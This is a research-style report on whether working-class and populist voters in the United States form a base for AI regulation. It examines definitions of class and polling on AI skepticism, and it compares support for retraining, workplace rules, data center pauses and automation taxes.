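# Working-class and populist constituencies for AI regulation

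## Who are working-class voters and populists, and what would make them a base for AI regulation?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people once thought only humans could do, such as writing, programming and holding a conversation. Federal and state lawmakers in the United States are arguing over how far to restrict it and who would support restrictions. Many Americans without college degrees or with low incomes distrust AI, and politicians on the populist left and the populist right now speak in their name. If those politicians have read their voters correctly, laws that limit or slow AI could draw support from a very large group. But the distrust people express in polls may not turn into votes or into demand for any particular law.

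The claim is hard to check because "working class" has no agreed definition and "AI regulation" covers largely unrelated laws.

### Who counts as working class

American pollsters mostly define the working class as people without a four-year college degree. By that definition, the working class made up 57% of voters in the 2024 House elections, according to ABC News' *National Exit Poll*. The definition is popular partly because almost every survey records education. *Defining the Working Class*, a paper from the think tank Demos, uses it too and adds that education is closely linked to the quality of a person's job.

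The parties now also divide by education. *Democrats Did Better With Non-College White Voters in 2026* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that white voters without degrees are about 40% of the electorate and split roughly evenly between the parties around 2000. By 2016 they favored Republicans two to one, while white graduates had moved toward Democrats. But these loyalties can change. *How Republicans got swept away by the blue tsunami in six charts* (Mesa, 2026) estimates that the Republican lead among all voters without degrees fell from 13 points in 2024 to 2 in the 2026 midterms.

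Defining the working class as people without college degrees makes the category too broad. The journalist Yglesias (2026), in *The futile quest to define class in America*, points out that it would include Bill Gates, who left college. It would also include Graham Platner, a former Senate candidate in Maine who owns a small business, is the son of a successful lawyer and dropped out of George Washington University. These are extreme cases, but non-college Americans as a group are not especially poor either. The political scientists Carnes and Lupu, in *The White Working Class and the 2016 Election*, cite earlier research which found that in 2004 whites without degrees were about as well off as the country as a whole.

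Defining class by income also has problems. A factory worker and a doctoral student at Princeton may both earn less than the median household, as Carnes and Lupu note, but nobody would put them in the same class. Incomes also change from year to year, and the same salary buys less in New York than in Omaha. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) describes an adjustment for local prices, which ranks a family with $40,200 in Pine Bluff, Arkansas, level with a family of the same size with $59,100 in San Francisco. Even among analysts who sort by income, cutoffs can differ by nearly $100,000. Pew's lower-income tier ends at about $51,900 for a household of three, while Economic Policy Institute's *The working class is more diverse than ever before* offers a definition that includes the bottom three quarters of households, up to about $150,000.

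Many researchers therefore combine education and income. Carnes and Lupu count people who have no degree and whose household income is below the median, which was nearly $60,000 in 2016. Abbott, Guastella and colleagues (2025), in *Working-Class Social and Economic Attitudes*, use a higher income limit, counting anyone without a degree in the bottom two thirds of incomes. They give the example of a grocery cashier and an intern at a tech start-up, who might earn the same for a while though only the cashier lives a working-class life. A September 2026 report from the same research center, the Center for Working-Class Politics, changed the range to household incomes of about $30,000 to $150,000. Potts (2026), in *The Term Working Class Is Useless*, called that definition "almost laughable". The definition oddly leaves out the poorest fifth of households.

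Scholars who study class often prefer to measure it by occupation. Working-class jobs (manual, service, clerical and informal work) make up more than half of the US labor force, according to Carnes and Lupu (2026), in *How to Elect More Working-Class Americans and Why It Matters*. They exclude police officers, farm owners and owners of businesses such as plumbing companies. They argue that the workplace shapes people's political views, whereas there is little evidence that money or a degree does so by itself. But surveys often don't ask about occupation, so researchers still use the stand-ins. The combined measure seems to be a decent one, since it classified people the same way as occupation did more than 80% of the time in 2016 survey data. Pew uses the narrower term "blue-collar" only for people who do physical work in certain industries. This excludes most office clerks, which matters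 for polls about AI because AI handles paperwork more readily than physical work like plumbing.

A few pollsters build an index from several kinds of hardship. Working Families Power, an advocacy group tied to the left-wing Working Families Party, commissioned a poll of 2,511 working-class registered voters, published in The New Republic. Its pollsters selected respondents by family income, education, type of work, homeownership and whether they had savings or other security to fall back on after losing a job. Such an index can reverse a familiar finding. *Identifying the Working Class*, a 2019 Data for Progress analysis, found that support for Donald Trump rose as education fell, but that the most economically insecure third of the same public supported him least.

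### Who claims the label

The remaining method is to ask people. In January 2026, Pew asked 8,512 adults how well the term "working class" described them, and 60% answered "extremely" or "very" well (Shepard, Hartig and colleagues, 2026, *Who Sees Themselves as Working Class?*). The share was 66% among people without a four-year degree and 50% among those with one.

Those percentages imply that about 62 of every 100 American adults have no degree. Of those 62, about 41 call themselves working class and 21 do not. Of the 38 graduates, 19 call themselves working class. The working class is therefore about the same size by education (62) as by self-description (60), but only 41 adults are in both groups, and 40 are in just one. A politician's claim that the working class wants a certain law could easily be true by one measure and false by the other.

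The total also depends on how the question is worded. Pew's respondents rated a single term, while Verasight's *Most Americans identify as middle class* reports an August 2025 survey in which 1,000 adults had to pick one class from a list. In that survey, 52% chose "middle class" and only 27% chose "working class". Presumably many Americans think of themselves as both.

In Pew's survey, middle-income adults were more likely to call themselves working class (67%) than lower-income adults (57%). Blue-collar workers were the most likely to do so, at 77%, but 61% of other workers did too. The link with schooling varied by race. Among white adults, 71% of those without degrees called themselves working class, compared with 48% of graduates. Among Black adults, graduates were more likely to do so than those without degrees (58% to 53%), and among Hispanic adults schooling made almost no difference.

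Republicans are more likely than Democrats to call themselves working class. Among Republicans and people who lean Republican, 67% did so, against 55% on the Democratic side, and the gap remained after Shepard and colleagues controlled for income, education, race, age and other traits. It is widest among people with upper incomes, where 61% of Republicans and 38% of Democrats claimed the label. The answer "working class" is therefore partly political. Carnes and Lupu distrust self-description for this reason, since some voters may start to call themselves working class if journalists keep saying that their party's voters are. The share of people who call themselves working class in Pew's surveys has risen from 54% to 60% since 2024. Schooling and incomes hardly change that much in two years, so the label has probably become more attractive.

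Politicians like another definition, which analysts mostly dislike. Platner told an interviewer that the working class is "essentially anybody who makes money from wages", a definition that includes surgeons and software engineers. Yglesias thinks this is too broad to be useful, and suspects it appeals to left-wing professionals because it lets them count themselves as working class.

### Populism, left and right

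Populism is politics that sets ordinary people against a self-serving elite. Its left and right forms differ mainly in who the elite is. Left populists oppose an economic elite of billionaires and large corporations who, they say, have arranged the economy for their own benefit. Senator Bernie Sanders is the best-known American example. Right populists more often oppose a cultural elite of educated liberals in universities, government and the media who, they say, look down on everyone else. A strategy report covered in Michigan Public's *To win over working class voters* (2026) urges Democrats to attack "a rigged economy" and to stop confirming right populism's story about liberal graduates who despise people without degrees. Both kinds of populist can treat technology companies as part of the elite, because the companies are very rich and most of the people who run them went to good universities.

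A populist's voters need not be working class. Zohran Mamdani won the New York mayoralty with especially strong support from younger and better-educated voters, and Yglesias argues that the audience for left-wing politics in general is mainly college graduates. Trump's 2016 coalition was also less working-class than its reputation suggests. Carnes and Lupu found that white people with no degree and a below-median household income made up 31% of his voters, almost exactly their share of Mitt Romney's in 2012, and that the typical Trump voter was fairly affluent. So if a populist fills rallies by attacking AI companies, the supporters may not be working class.

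### Five kinds of AI policy

Restrictive AI policy is law that limits or slows the building or use of AI. Some of it covers only the most advanced systems. For example, a government could require developers to test new models for dangerous abilities before release, or forbid them to build systems beyond a set level of capability. Such laws matter most to AI safety advocates, the groups and researchers who worry mainly that advanced AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe.

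Workplace rules can require employers to give notice before replacing workers with software, or limit automated monitoring and firing. Limits on data centers, the large computing sites on which AI runs, range from charging operators the full cost of their electricity to a moratorium, a temporary ban on new construction. Child protection includes measures such as age limits for chatbots. Taxes on companies that replace workers with AI would fund retraining or compensation. Such a tax doesn't forbid anything, but it is included here because it makes automating a job more expensive.

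A voter can have good reasons to want one of these policies and not another. Testing rules for a handful of large developers would do nothing for a warehouse worker whose shifts are set by software. A data center moratorium might please a household worried about its power bill but deprive an electrician of two years of work. The tax would raise money only if AI companies do well. The Working Families Power poll shows this pattern, though its sponsor campaigns for several of the policies in question. At least 80% of its working-class respondents wanted government help with retraining for people who lose jobs to AI, and 60% wanted a pause on data center construction to study the effects. According to The New Republic, they did not want to halt AI innovation, so the first two results should not be taken as support for a law to stop the most powerful systems.

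The dispute over preemption involves all five kinds. Preemption is federal law or action that stops states from making or enforcing their own AI rules. Depending on how Congress drafts it, it could override a state's child-safety law along with its testing law, so people who agree on nothing else about AI can end up opposing it together.

### Five tests of a constituency

A constituency here means a group that shares a demand, gives it weight in politics and has organizations to press it. The five tests below break this definition down. They are this report's own way of organizing the evidence, and political scientists might well choose a different one.

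1. Most of the group holds the view. This is the easiest test to pass and the easiest to fudge, since the answer can depend on whether "the group" means people without degrees, people with low incomes or people who call themselves working class.

2. The group holds the view more strongly than other people do. If graduates and professionals want the same law just as much, the law has broad public support, which may be better for its chances, but it has no special base in the working class. The 2026 elections offer a comparison from outside AI. Democrats gained 7 points among white voters without degrees, and a headline could have made a story of that alone, but they gained 5 among white graduates too. Hopkins concluded that there was nothing unique about the shift.

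3. The view affects votes. Political scientists call this salience: how much an issue counts when people decide how to vote, as distinct from what they think about it. Someone may tell a pollster that AI needs strict rules and then vote entirely on grocery prices.

4. Organizations press it. Unions, parties and campaign groups turn an opinion into meetings with legislators, money and candidates. Working-class people need them more than most, because they have so few representatives of their own. People from working-class jobs almost never go on to hold elected office in the United States, as Carnes and Lupu show, so somebody else nearly always does the speaking, and that person may have other priorities.

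5. The group's demands match the policy on offer. A majority for retraining money is no help to a bill on testing advanced models, except perhaps as a bargaining chip.

The answers can differ across the five kinds of policy, so working-class voters could well be a base for data center limits but not for rules on the most advanced systems. Some tests also matter more than others. A policy that fails the second can still become law if the general public supports it. Failing the third or fourth is more serious, because legislators can and often do ignore a majority that doesn't vote based on the issue and has no one to press it for them.

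## Are people with less education or income more skeptical of AI, and do they want more regulation?

Reports on polls about AI often treat three separate opinions as one: expecting no benefit from AI, fearing it, and wanting the government to regulate it. Whether Americans expect to gain from AI differs greatly by class, while fear of it varies little by education and only modestly by income. The most detailed study found somewhat less support for regulation among people with little education or income, although the same people cared more about safety when they had to choose.

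*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) summarizes earlier research suggesting that younger and better-educated people tended to be optimistic about AI, while older and less-educated people tended to be skeptical or fearful. In the United States, however, adults under 30 are now the most pessimistic age group. Better-educated Americans are still more hopeful about AI, but for the most part, less-educated Americans are not more fearful.

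### Who expects to gain

The widest class difference comes from a June 2026 survey of 1,533 Americans who had a job or wanted one. The polling company Ipsos ran it for Groundwork Collaborative, a liberal group. Respondents with jobs chose one of five predictions: AI would replace their job, improve it by helping with some tasks, make it harder, make it less fulfilling, or not affect it (Ipsos, *Groundwork Collaborative Survey*, 2026). Overall, 34% chose improvement and 34% chose no effect. But 46% of college graduates expected an improvement, compared with 19% of workers with a high school education (Groundwork Collaborative, *AI at Work*, 2026).

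The gap by income is probably similar. About 40% of workers earning $100,000 or more expected AI to improve their jobs, and Semafor reports 19% for those earning under $50,000. Semafor may have mixed up two groups, because Groundwork's brief gives the 19% figure only for workers with a high school education. But many workers belong to both groups, so the true figure for low earners is probably close to 19%.

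Workers who don't expect to gain from AI may not expect to lose from it either. Groundwork Collaborative stresses that more than one in five workers earning under $50,000 think AI will make their job harder or less fulfilling, but that is about average, since 24% of all employed respondents gave one of those two answers. Much of the difference in how hopeful workers are may come from people who think AI has little to do with their work. Only 21% of blue-collar workers use it on the job at least monthly, compared with 54% of white-collar workers, and people who have never needed it have no particular reason to think it will improve their work.

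Expectations about AI's effects outside work also differ by income. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which Pew asked 5,119 adults in February what they expect AI to do over the next 20 years. Pew's middle income tier runs from about $51,900 to $155,600 for a household of three.

| Family income | Good for society | Bad for society | Not sure | Good for me | Bad for me | Not sure |
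|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 14% | 40% | 19% | 17% | 32% | 27% |
| Middle | 16% | 42% | 11% | 22% | 32% | 16% |
| Upper | 23% | 33% | 8% | 34% | 24% | 11% |

Nearly all the others expected equal amounts of good and bad. Upper-income adults were twice as likely as lower-income adults to think AI would be good for them personally, and they were the only income group in which more people expected to gain than to lose.

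### Who is afraid

When Ipsos asked the same workers about work in general, the class difference disappeared. Two-thirds (67%) expected AI to make workers' experience worse by eliminating jobs and increasing pressure, while 30% expected it to free up time and help with harder tasks. Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* (2026) describes this view as consistent across education and income. Another Ipsos poll from the same month found that 53% of Americans feared AI could put someone in their household out of work. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports that this fear was also fairly even across education levels.

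On some questions, graduates are gloomier. In a May 2026 YouGov poll for CBS News (2026), 73% of white graduates thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in the country, compared with 66% of white people without a degree. The two groups had roughly 500 and 800 members, so chance alone can produce a gap of 6 or 7 points. Graduates may not really be more worried, but this poll gives little reason to think they are less worried.

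CBS also asked what AI companies are trying to achieve. White people without degrees were about as cynical as white graduates, but less likely to think the companies also wanted to help ordinary people. Among non-graduates, 77% thought the companies wanted to replace human workers and 79% thought they wanted more power for themselves, compared with 80% and 82% of graduates. But 64% of non-graduates thought the companies wanted to make people's tasks easier, compared with 75% of graduates.

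A second YouGov poll, taken for The Economist at the end of May, gives weaker evidence that graduates are more pessimistic about AI. Weimer (2026), in *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It*, reports that 32% of graduates were more negative than positive about AI's effect on the economy and sees "a stronger sense of foreboding" among them. But the figure for all adults was 29%, and the poll's margin of error was 3.5 points (The Economist/YouGov, 2026). There is evidence that pessimism about AI's effect on the economy is common at every level of education. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) notes that in an Economist/YouGov poll from February, more people in every education group expected a negative effect than a positive one.

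*AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, by Blue Rose Research, reports a January 2026 poll that asked whether people were optimistic or pessimistic about the future development of AI. Among white people without degrees, 41% were optimistic and 43% pessimistic, compared with 46% and 44% of white graduates. Graduates were more optimistic but no less pessimistic because fewer of them gave neither answer. Black and Hispanic respondents were more optimistic than pessimistic (47% to 33% and 46% to 36%). Since Black and Hispanic Americans are less likely than white Americans to have degrees, comparing only white people probably makes the working class look more hostile to AI than it is.

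Wording affected the answers far more than class did in that survey. When Blue Rose asked about AI's long-term impact "on society as a whole", only 18% of respondents were optimistic, compared with 44% on the other question. That 26-point gap is about five times the difference in optimism between white graduates and white non-graduates. Comparing a figure for the working class from one poll with a figure for everyone else from another can therefore mistake a difference in wording for a difference in class.

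Views of AI differ somewhat more by income than by education. In the Pew survey, 40% of lower-income adults expected AI to be bad for society, compared with 33% of upper-income adults. But middle-income adults were just as negative as lower-income ones, and Pew's middle tier includes families with three times the income of some working-class households. The gap is therefore better described as affluent people worrying less than as working-class people worrying more.

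Hope and fear about AI can also go together. An October 2024 Pew Research Center survey let workers report more than one emotion about AI at work. Graduates were more likely than other workers to be hopeful (44% to 30%) but also more likely to be worried (57% to 48%). By income, hope rose from 30% among lower-income workers to 45% among upper-income workers, while worry hardly changed. Opinion has soured since then, but the survey suggests that a poll with optimism and pessimism at opposite ends of one scale can miss how graduates see AI, which is more present in their working lives as both an aid and a threat.

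### A high level and a large gap

A level is the share of a group that holds a view, and a gap is the difference between two groups' levels. The Ipsos survey has a good example of each.

Most people who hold a view can lack a college degree even when education has no bearing on who holds it. About 62% of American adults have no degree. Suppose that 67% of adults with degrees and 67% of those without believe AI will make work worse. Of every 100 adults, 67 would then be pessimists, about 42 without a degree and 25 with one. People without degrees would be 62% of the pessimists only because they are 62% of all adults, and knowing whether someone has a degree would not help predict what they think. A politician could still truthfully say that two-thirds of Americans without degrees fear what AI will do to work, and that most of the people who fear it have no degree, which would make it sound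 like a working-class cause.

According to Groundwork Collaborative, 10% of workers earning under $50,000 believe AI will replace their own job, compared with 5% of high earners. Low earners are twice as likely to expect replacement, but nine in ten of them do not expect it.

Polls that interview only working-class people can measure their views, but cannot show whether they are more skeptical of AI, or more supportive of regulating it, than other people are. For example, Gold reports in *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* that 52% of lower-wage workers feel negative about AI, but the pollsters interviewed no higher-paid people for comparison.

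### Who wants regulation

Support for AI regulation is harder to study than fear of AI, because nearly everyone supports regulation in principle and people may mean different things by it. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) addressed this in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* by asking people a general question and then making them choose. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country.

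For the general question, people rated how much they agreed that "AI requires regulation" on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 5 meaning "somewhat agree". The average was 5.28 across all seven countries and 5.40 in the United States.

Respondents then saw pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal had three features, which a computer set at random:

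- its purpose, either to strengthen people's safety against AI harms or to strengthen technological innovation
- who would write the rules, either government authorities or technology firms
- whether the rules would be national or international

In this conjoint experiment, each person judged nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. They chose one proposal from each pair and rated both. Having to choose makes people prioritize among things they might otherwise all endorse. Because the proposals' features vary at random, differences in how often people choose a proposal can be attributed to those features.

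Safety mattered most to people. Proposals aimed at safety won about 56% of the time, 12.5 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. Putting government in charge instead of firms added about 3 points to a proposal's support, as did making the rules international. Americans preferred safety more strongly, by 16.8 points, but showed no clear preference between national and international rules. On workplace AI, the preference for safety was 12.1 points, nearly the same as across all topics, but people did not clearly prefer government to technology firms for writing the rules.

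These results compare support for different proposals, and even the less popular ones scored above the midpoint of the seven-point scale. A safety purpose raised a proposal's rating by only about 0.2 points. Respondents also didn't have to accept slower growth or more expensive products in exchange for safety. "AI harms" could cover anything from a lost job to human extinction, so the result doesn't show which of the five kinds of policy people had in mind.

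Lundgren and Tallberg then looked at class, with two results that seem to conflict.

Agreement that AI requires regulation rises with education and income. The differences below are estimates with other traits held equal, including age, occupation, views of AI's risks and knowledge of AI. Compared with people in the lowest education category, those in the middle category scored 0.50 points higher and those in the highest scored 0.66 points higher. For income, the differences were 0.39 and 0.62. Someone in the top category of both would therefore score nearly 1.3 points above someone in the bottom category of both. People who see AI mainly as a risk scored 0.63 points higher than people who see it mainly as an opportunity, about the same as the difference between the highest and lowest income categories. Occupation made no significant difference, including between manual workers and professionals.

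Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, a high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 people who had none of the three. They left out everyone in between. The elite's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker, but their preference for government over technology firms was 8.6 points stronger.

Both results can be true because people were answering different questions. In one, they said whether AI should have rules at all, and in the other, they chose between proposals and so decided what the rules should be for. A supermarket worker might only "somewhat agree" that AI needs regulation and yet pick the safer proposal every time. A finance director might strongly agree, but have in mind clear rules that help companies bring products to market. If so, the word "regulation" would appeal more to the finance director, and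 a promise to protect people from AI more to the supermarket worker.

The evidence for both class results is weaker than the evidence for the general preference for safety. The education result is weak evidence about differences between Americans with and without a four-year degree, which is where American pollsters draw the line. Lundgren and Tallberg's lowest category contains only people who did not finish secondary school, who were 7% of the American sample. Americans with a high school diploma or some college are in the middle category, which differed from the highest by just 0.16 points. The lowest category also had only about 60 people in Britain and 80 in South Africa, and the pollsters gave some respondents in those countries 16 times the normal weight to make the samples representative. The income result is stronger, since about half of the American respondents were in the low-income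 category. But these estimates pool all seven countries, and the pattern within the United States could be different.

Careless answers may also account for some of the difference. About 39% of all respondents, and 44% of Americans, failed a check that they were reading the questions. Random answers average out near the middle of the scale, which looks like lukewarm support. If people with less schooling answered carelessly more often, their support for regulation would seem weaker than it is.

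Lundgren and Tallberg did not plan the elite comparison before they collected the data, and they list no adjustment for country. The elite group probably contains many Indian and Chinese respondents, because far more people in those two samples had high incomes (48% and 35%) than in the American or British samples (13% and 14%). Indian and Chinese respondents also had the weakest preferences for safety (3.0 and 1.3 points). Some of the 8.5-point difference between elites and others could therefore be a difference between countries. The result is worth following up, but it is not good evidence that American professionals care less about AI safety than American workers do.

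The evidence doesn't favor distrust of government as an explanation for weaker working-class support for regulation. Across the seven countries, trust in government had no significant effect on whether people thought AI required regulation. In the CBS poll, 67% of white non-graduates doubted that US government policy would make sure AI is used appropriately, compared with 72% of white graduates.

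### Unsure or unfamiliar

People with low incomes are more likely to have no opinion about AI. In the Pew survey, 27% of lower-income adults were not sure how AI would affect them personally, compared with 11% of upper-income adults. This explains only a small part of why fewer lower-income adults are hopeful. Among those who gave an answer, 24% expected AI to be good for them, compared with 38% of upper-income adults.

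Excluding those who were "not sure", 44% of lower-income adults and 27% of upper-income adults expected AI to be bad for them. This 17-point gap is wider than the 8-point gap in the full sample. The many "not sure" answers seem to hide some pessimism among lower-income adults about their own prospects. This is the best evidence in these polls for a class difference in fear, though it assumes that the undecided are not unusually optimistic about AI.

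Familiarity with AI explains more of people's optimism about it than of their pessimism. 41% of lower-income adults use chatbots, compared with 66% of upper-income adults, and they are also less likely to have heard a lot about AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 20% of people who had heard a lot expected AI to be good for society, compared with 13% of those who had heard a little, but nearly the same share of each group (39% and 41%) expected it to be bad. Optimism could also lead people to use AI more, and someone whose job AI makes easier has a reason both to use it and to like it.

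Americans have become more concerned about AI as they have heard more about it. The share who have heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in late 2022 to 48% in early 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share who feel more concerned than excited about it rose from 38% to 52%, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). AI companies that hope working-class voters will view AI more favorably once they have used it may be disappointed.

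Support for regulation seems to depend less on familiarity with AI than on class. Lundgren and Tallberg tested people's knowledge with three questions, such as which of four companies develops AI. Those who got all three right scored 0.26 points higher on support for regulation. The differences by education and income were larger, and they remained after adjustment for knowledge.

### Class compared with age and party

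Most working-class Americans are skeptical of AI, whether class is defined by education or income, but so are most other Americans. Working-class Americans differ in how few of them expect to benefit from AI.

Other divisions are at least as large. In the Pew survey, lower-income adults were 7 points more likely than upper-income adults to expect AI to be bad for society. Women were also 7 points more likely than men to expect this, and adults under 30 were 13 points more likely than those 65 and older. The division by party is even larger. In the CBS poll, 74% of Democrats thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, compared with 56% of Republicans. Party may partly explain why graduates were slightly more pessimistic in that poll, since white graduates are now more Democratic than white people without degrees.

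Views on what the government should do also differ by party. In March 2026, Blue Rose Research asked whether the government should put more weight on helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limits tech companies' profits, or on helping those companies innovate. Overall, 58% chose the workers and 20% the companies. Among people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 67% chose the workers. Trump voters also favored the workers, by 50% to 24%.

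Some of these party differences are recent and could change again. In 2024, more Republicans than Democrats doubted the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. By 2026, the share of Republicans with doubts had fallen from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats had risen by 20 points to 74%, Gottfried and colleagues report. The main reason is probably that the White House changed hands in between. A politician who takes up AI regulation on behalf of the working class would represent the majority view within it, but would have to compete for those voters with party loyalties that already shape their views on AI.

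## What do working-class voters fear from AI, and which policies do they support?

Working-class voters worry that AI will destroy jobs, and the policy they support most is retraining for people who lose them. Smaller majorities want to tax companies that replace workers and to pause data center construction. But most of these figures come from groups that campaign for such policies, and Americans in general seem to want similar policies.

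### Job losses

In June 2026, Working Families Power commissioned the most detailed poll of working-class opinion on AI. The poll defined class by an index of hardships, not by education alone, and included extra interviews in swing districts. The New Republic reports that 73% of respondents were concerned that AI would lead to job losses in the United States, and 62% worried that it could affect their own job, their household income or the jobs of people close to them.

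Only 58% thought AI would hurt working-class families overall, so at least 15% were concerned about job losses but did not expect AI to hurt these families overall. Some of them may think other people will lose jobs. According to Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act*, majorities expected AI to hurt truckers and delivery drivers, retail and service workers, office workers, and writers and designers.

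Free training or education for displaced workers had the most support (84%), followed by rules to make companies share their gains from AI through higher pay, better benefits or shorter hours (79%). A tax on large companies that replace workers with AI, with the money going to a fund for the unemployed, had 69% support. The New Republic lists a tax among the policies that 80% or more supported, so the pollsters may have asked about it in more than one way. A pause on data center construction to study its effects had 60% support.

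Support was lower for the policies that would do more to hold AI back. Retraining would restrict nobody, while the tax would make automation more expensive and the pause would temporarily stop some building. This fits with The New Republic's report that these voters did not want to halt AI innovation. But about 80% or more thought companies should have to give notice before replacing jobs with AI, making that restriction almost as popular as retraining.

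### Monitoring and human decisions

On May 12, 2026, the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, released a David Binder Research poll about how employers use AI on their current workers. The most popular proposal, with 95% support, was to "require a human to be the final decision-maker" on issues that affect individual workers and their employment, according to People's World's *Voters trust unions over corporations to deal with AI*. About 85% wanted workers to have a say in how technology for their work is designed.

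In the AFL-CIO's *Over 9 in 10 Favor Pro-Worker AI Agenda*, 94% of respondents said workers should know if AI is tracking their work. Among people with jobs, only 7% said their employer had disclosed how or when it uses AI to track work, and 70% said their employer had not. The AFL-CIO treats this as a gap between what workers expect and what employers tell them, but some of the 70% presumably work for employers that don't use AI to monitor anyone and so have nothing to disclose.

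The AFL-CIO also says that working people "overwhelmingly trust unions" to protect them from AI, but the figures in People's World are more modest. On this issue, 38% of voters rated unions positively, 12% rated them negatively, and half did neither. Unions were still far ahead of the Democratic Party (17% positive), the Republican Party (10%) and employers (6%). An earlier survey for the AFL-CIO, in August 2025, found wider trust in unions, but it used an easier question. Respondents said how much they trusted various groups "overall", and the AFL-CIO counted the answer "some" as trust. By that measure, 51% of workers who trusted neither party trusted unions.

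The AFL-CIO describes its respondents as working people, but the poll does not isolate the working class, since lawyers and retired executives could take part. People's World describes a sample of 1,164 registered voters, including extra union members, while Digital Watch's *Workers demand human oversight as AI reshapes workplaces in USA* gives 1,588 respondents. The stated margin of error of 2.9 points matches a simple random sample of 1,164. The results show that workplace rules are popular with voters, and that working-class voters would have to differ greatly from voters overall to oppose them.

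Other AFL-CIO polling found less support for similar demands. The School Leader's *Voters Demand AI Guardrails and Trust Labor to Lead* reports that 85% thought workers must know if AI is monitoring them and 72% wanted workers to have a voice in how employers introduce AI, which are 9 and 13 points below the Binder results. The demands are popular in both, but the wording probably contributed to any figure above 90%.

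### Data centers

Opposition to data centers has grown faster than any other complaint about AI that pollsters have tracked this year. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked American adults whether they would support or oppose new data centers in their area. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that opposition rose from 49% to 61% between the February–March and June–July surveys, while support fell from 21% to 14%. The share strongly opposed rose from 31% to 44%, and the share somewhat opposed fell slightly.

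This trend is unusually good evidence because 1,241 of about 1,320 people took part in both surveys. Most of the change therefore came from people changing their minds. Opposition rose most among Republicans, from 39% to 54%, while among Democrats it rose from 57% to 69%. Annenberg published results by party, age and use of AI, but not by education or income, so the results don't show whether working-class people led the change.

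The size of the majority depends on the answers a pollster offers. In March, Annenberg found 49% opposed, while *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that Gallup found 71%. Gallup offered four answers, from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose", with no neutral option, whereas 30% of Annenberg's respondents chose "neither". In November, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* put opposition among voters at 57%. The pollsters and samples differ, so this isn't necessarily a decline from Annenberg's 61%.

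People's views of data centers may reflect their views of AI itself. In an experiment comparing data centers with warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills, University of Virginia researchers concluded that people weigh the pros and cons of the other facilities but judge the AI industry as a whole when they consider a data center (National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026)). Annenberg's results fit this explanation poorly, so something about the buildings themselves must matter too. Opposition to data centers rose 12 points while expectations of AI's effect on the country hardly changed. Heavy users of AI were also much less negative about AI than people who never use it, but almost as likely to oppose a data center nearby (60% compared with 64%) (Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026)).

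### Sponsors, costs and comparisons

Working Families Power and the AFL-CIO both want politicians to act on their polls. A Working Families Power spokesman told The New Republic that AI "might be the biggest political realignment issue of our lifetime". A sponsor can choose which proposals to test and how to describe them, though its interest in the results doesn't make the figures false. Working Families Power asked voters whether they agreed that AI "should work for working people" and not only enrich billionaires while others fear for their jobs. Few people seem likely to object to the first half, so it is surprising that only 73% agreed.

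Business groups do the same. *2025 National Survey on Unions* (Spencer, 2025), a US Chamber of Commerce poll of 1,000 registered voters, reported "strong public skepticism" of specific union-backed proposals. The AFL-CIO found 75% support for strengthening union contracts, and a legislator could truthfully quote either poll.

Most of the questions also mention no drawbacks. A rule that a human must make every employment decision could slow hiring, and a pause on data centers would eliminate some construction jobs, which is one reason unions are wary of it. Voters who support these policies in a poll may not have considered these effects. One exception is an October 2026 poll by Inquire, a firm run by a Republican pollster, which asked likely voters in Iowa and Ohio whether the country should adopt "reasonable" AI safety measures even if doing so sometimes meant losing the lead in a worldwide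 race. *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 67% said yes in both states. When the same poll asked about government testing of AI before release, without mentioning the race, 85% and 87% were in favor. Mentioning the drawback seems to have reduced support without threatening the majority, though the two questions differ in other ways and the word "reasonable" encourages a yes. Losing a race is also a more remote harm than losing a construction job.

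Working Families Power interviewed only working-class voters, so any comparison has to rely on polls of broader groups, which asked somewhat different questions. These polls include Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg surveys and a poll in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026).

| Subject | Working-class voters (Working Families Power) | Broader samples |
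|---|---|---|
| Jobs in the country | 73% concerned about losses | About 70% think AI will cut jobs (Quinnipiac University Poll) |
| Personal effects | 62% worried about their own job, household income or people close to them | 29% worried about losing their own job or hours (Annenberg Public Policy Center) |
| Data centers | 60% want a pause to study effects | 49% support a moratorium, 16% oppose it (Axios) |

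The classes do not really differ on national job losses. The gap in personal worry is probably smaller than it looks, because Annenberg asked only about people's own jobs and 30% of its respondents weren't working. About 41% of those who were working were worried. The 11-point difference on data centers could reflect class or the question's mention of a study, which makes a pause sound more sensible. Many voters in every class also want politicians to act. Harbath's *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports that 81% of American voters consider it important or essential for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection.

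Polling by the Working Class Project, which studies why working-class voters are leaving the Democrats, raises a different doubt. In August 2025, the project surveyed 3,000 people in 21 states who called themselves working class. They had favored Trump by seven points in 2024. Asked to choose between Democratic economic messages, they preferred one about rewarding hard work to one about overhauling broken systems and criticizing the wealthy (Working Class Project, in *Working Class Voters Want Dems to Focus on Valuing Work*). In focus groups, voters had said that attacks on wealth sounded like punishment for success.

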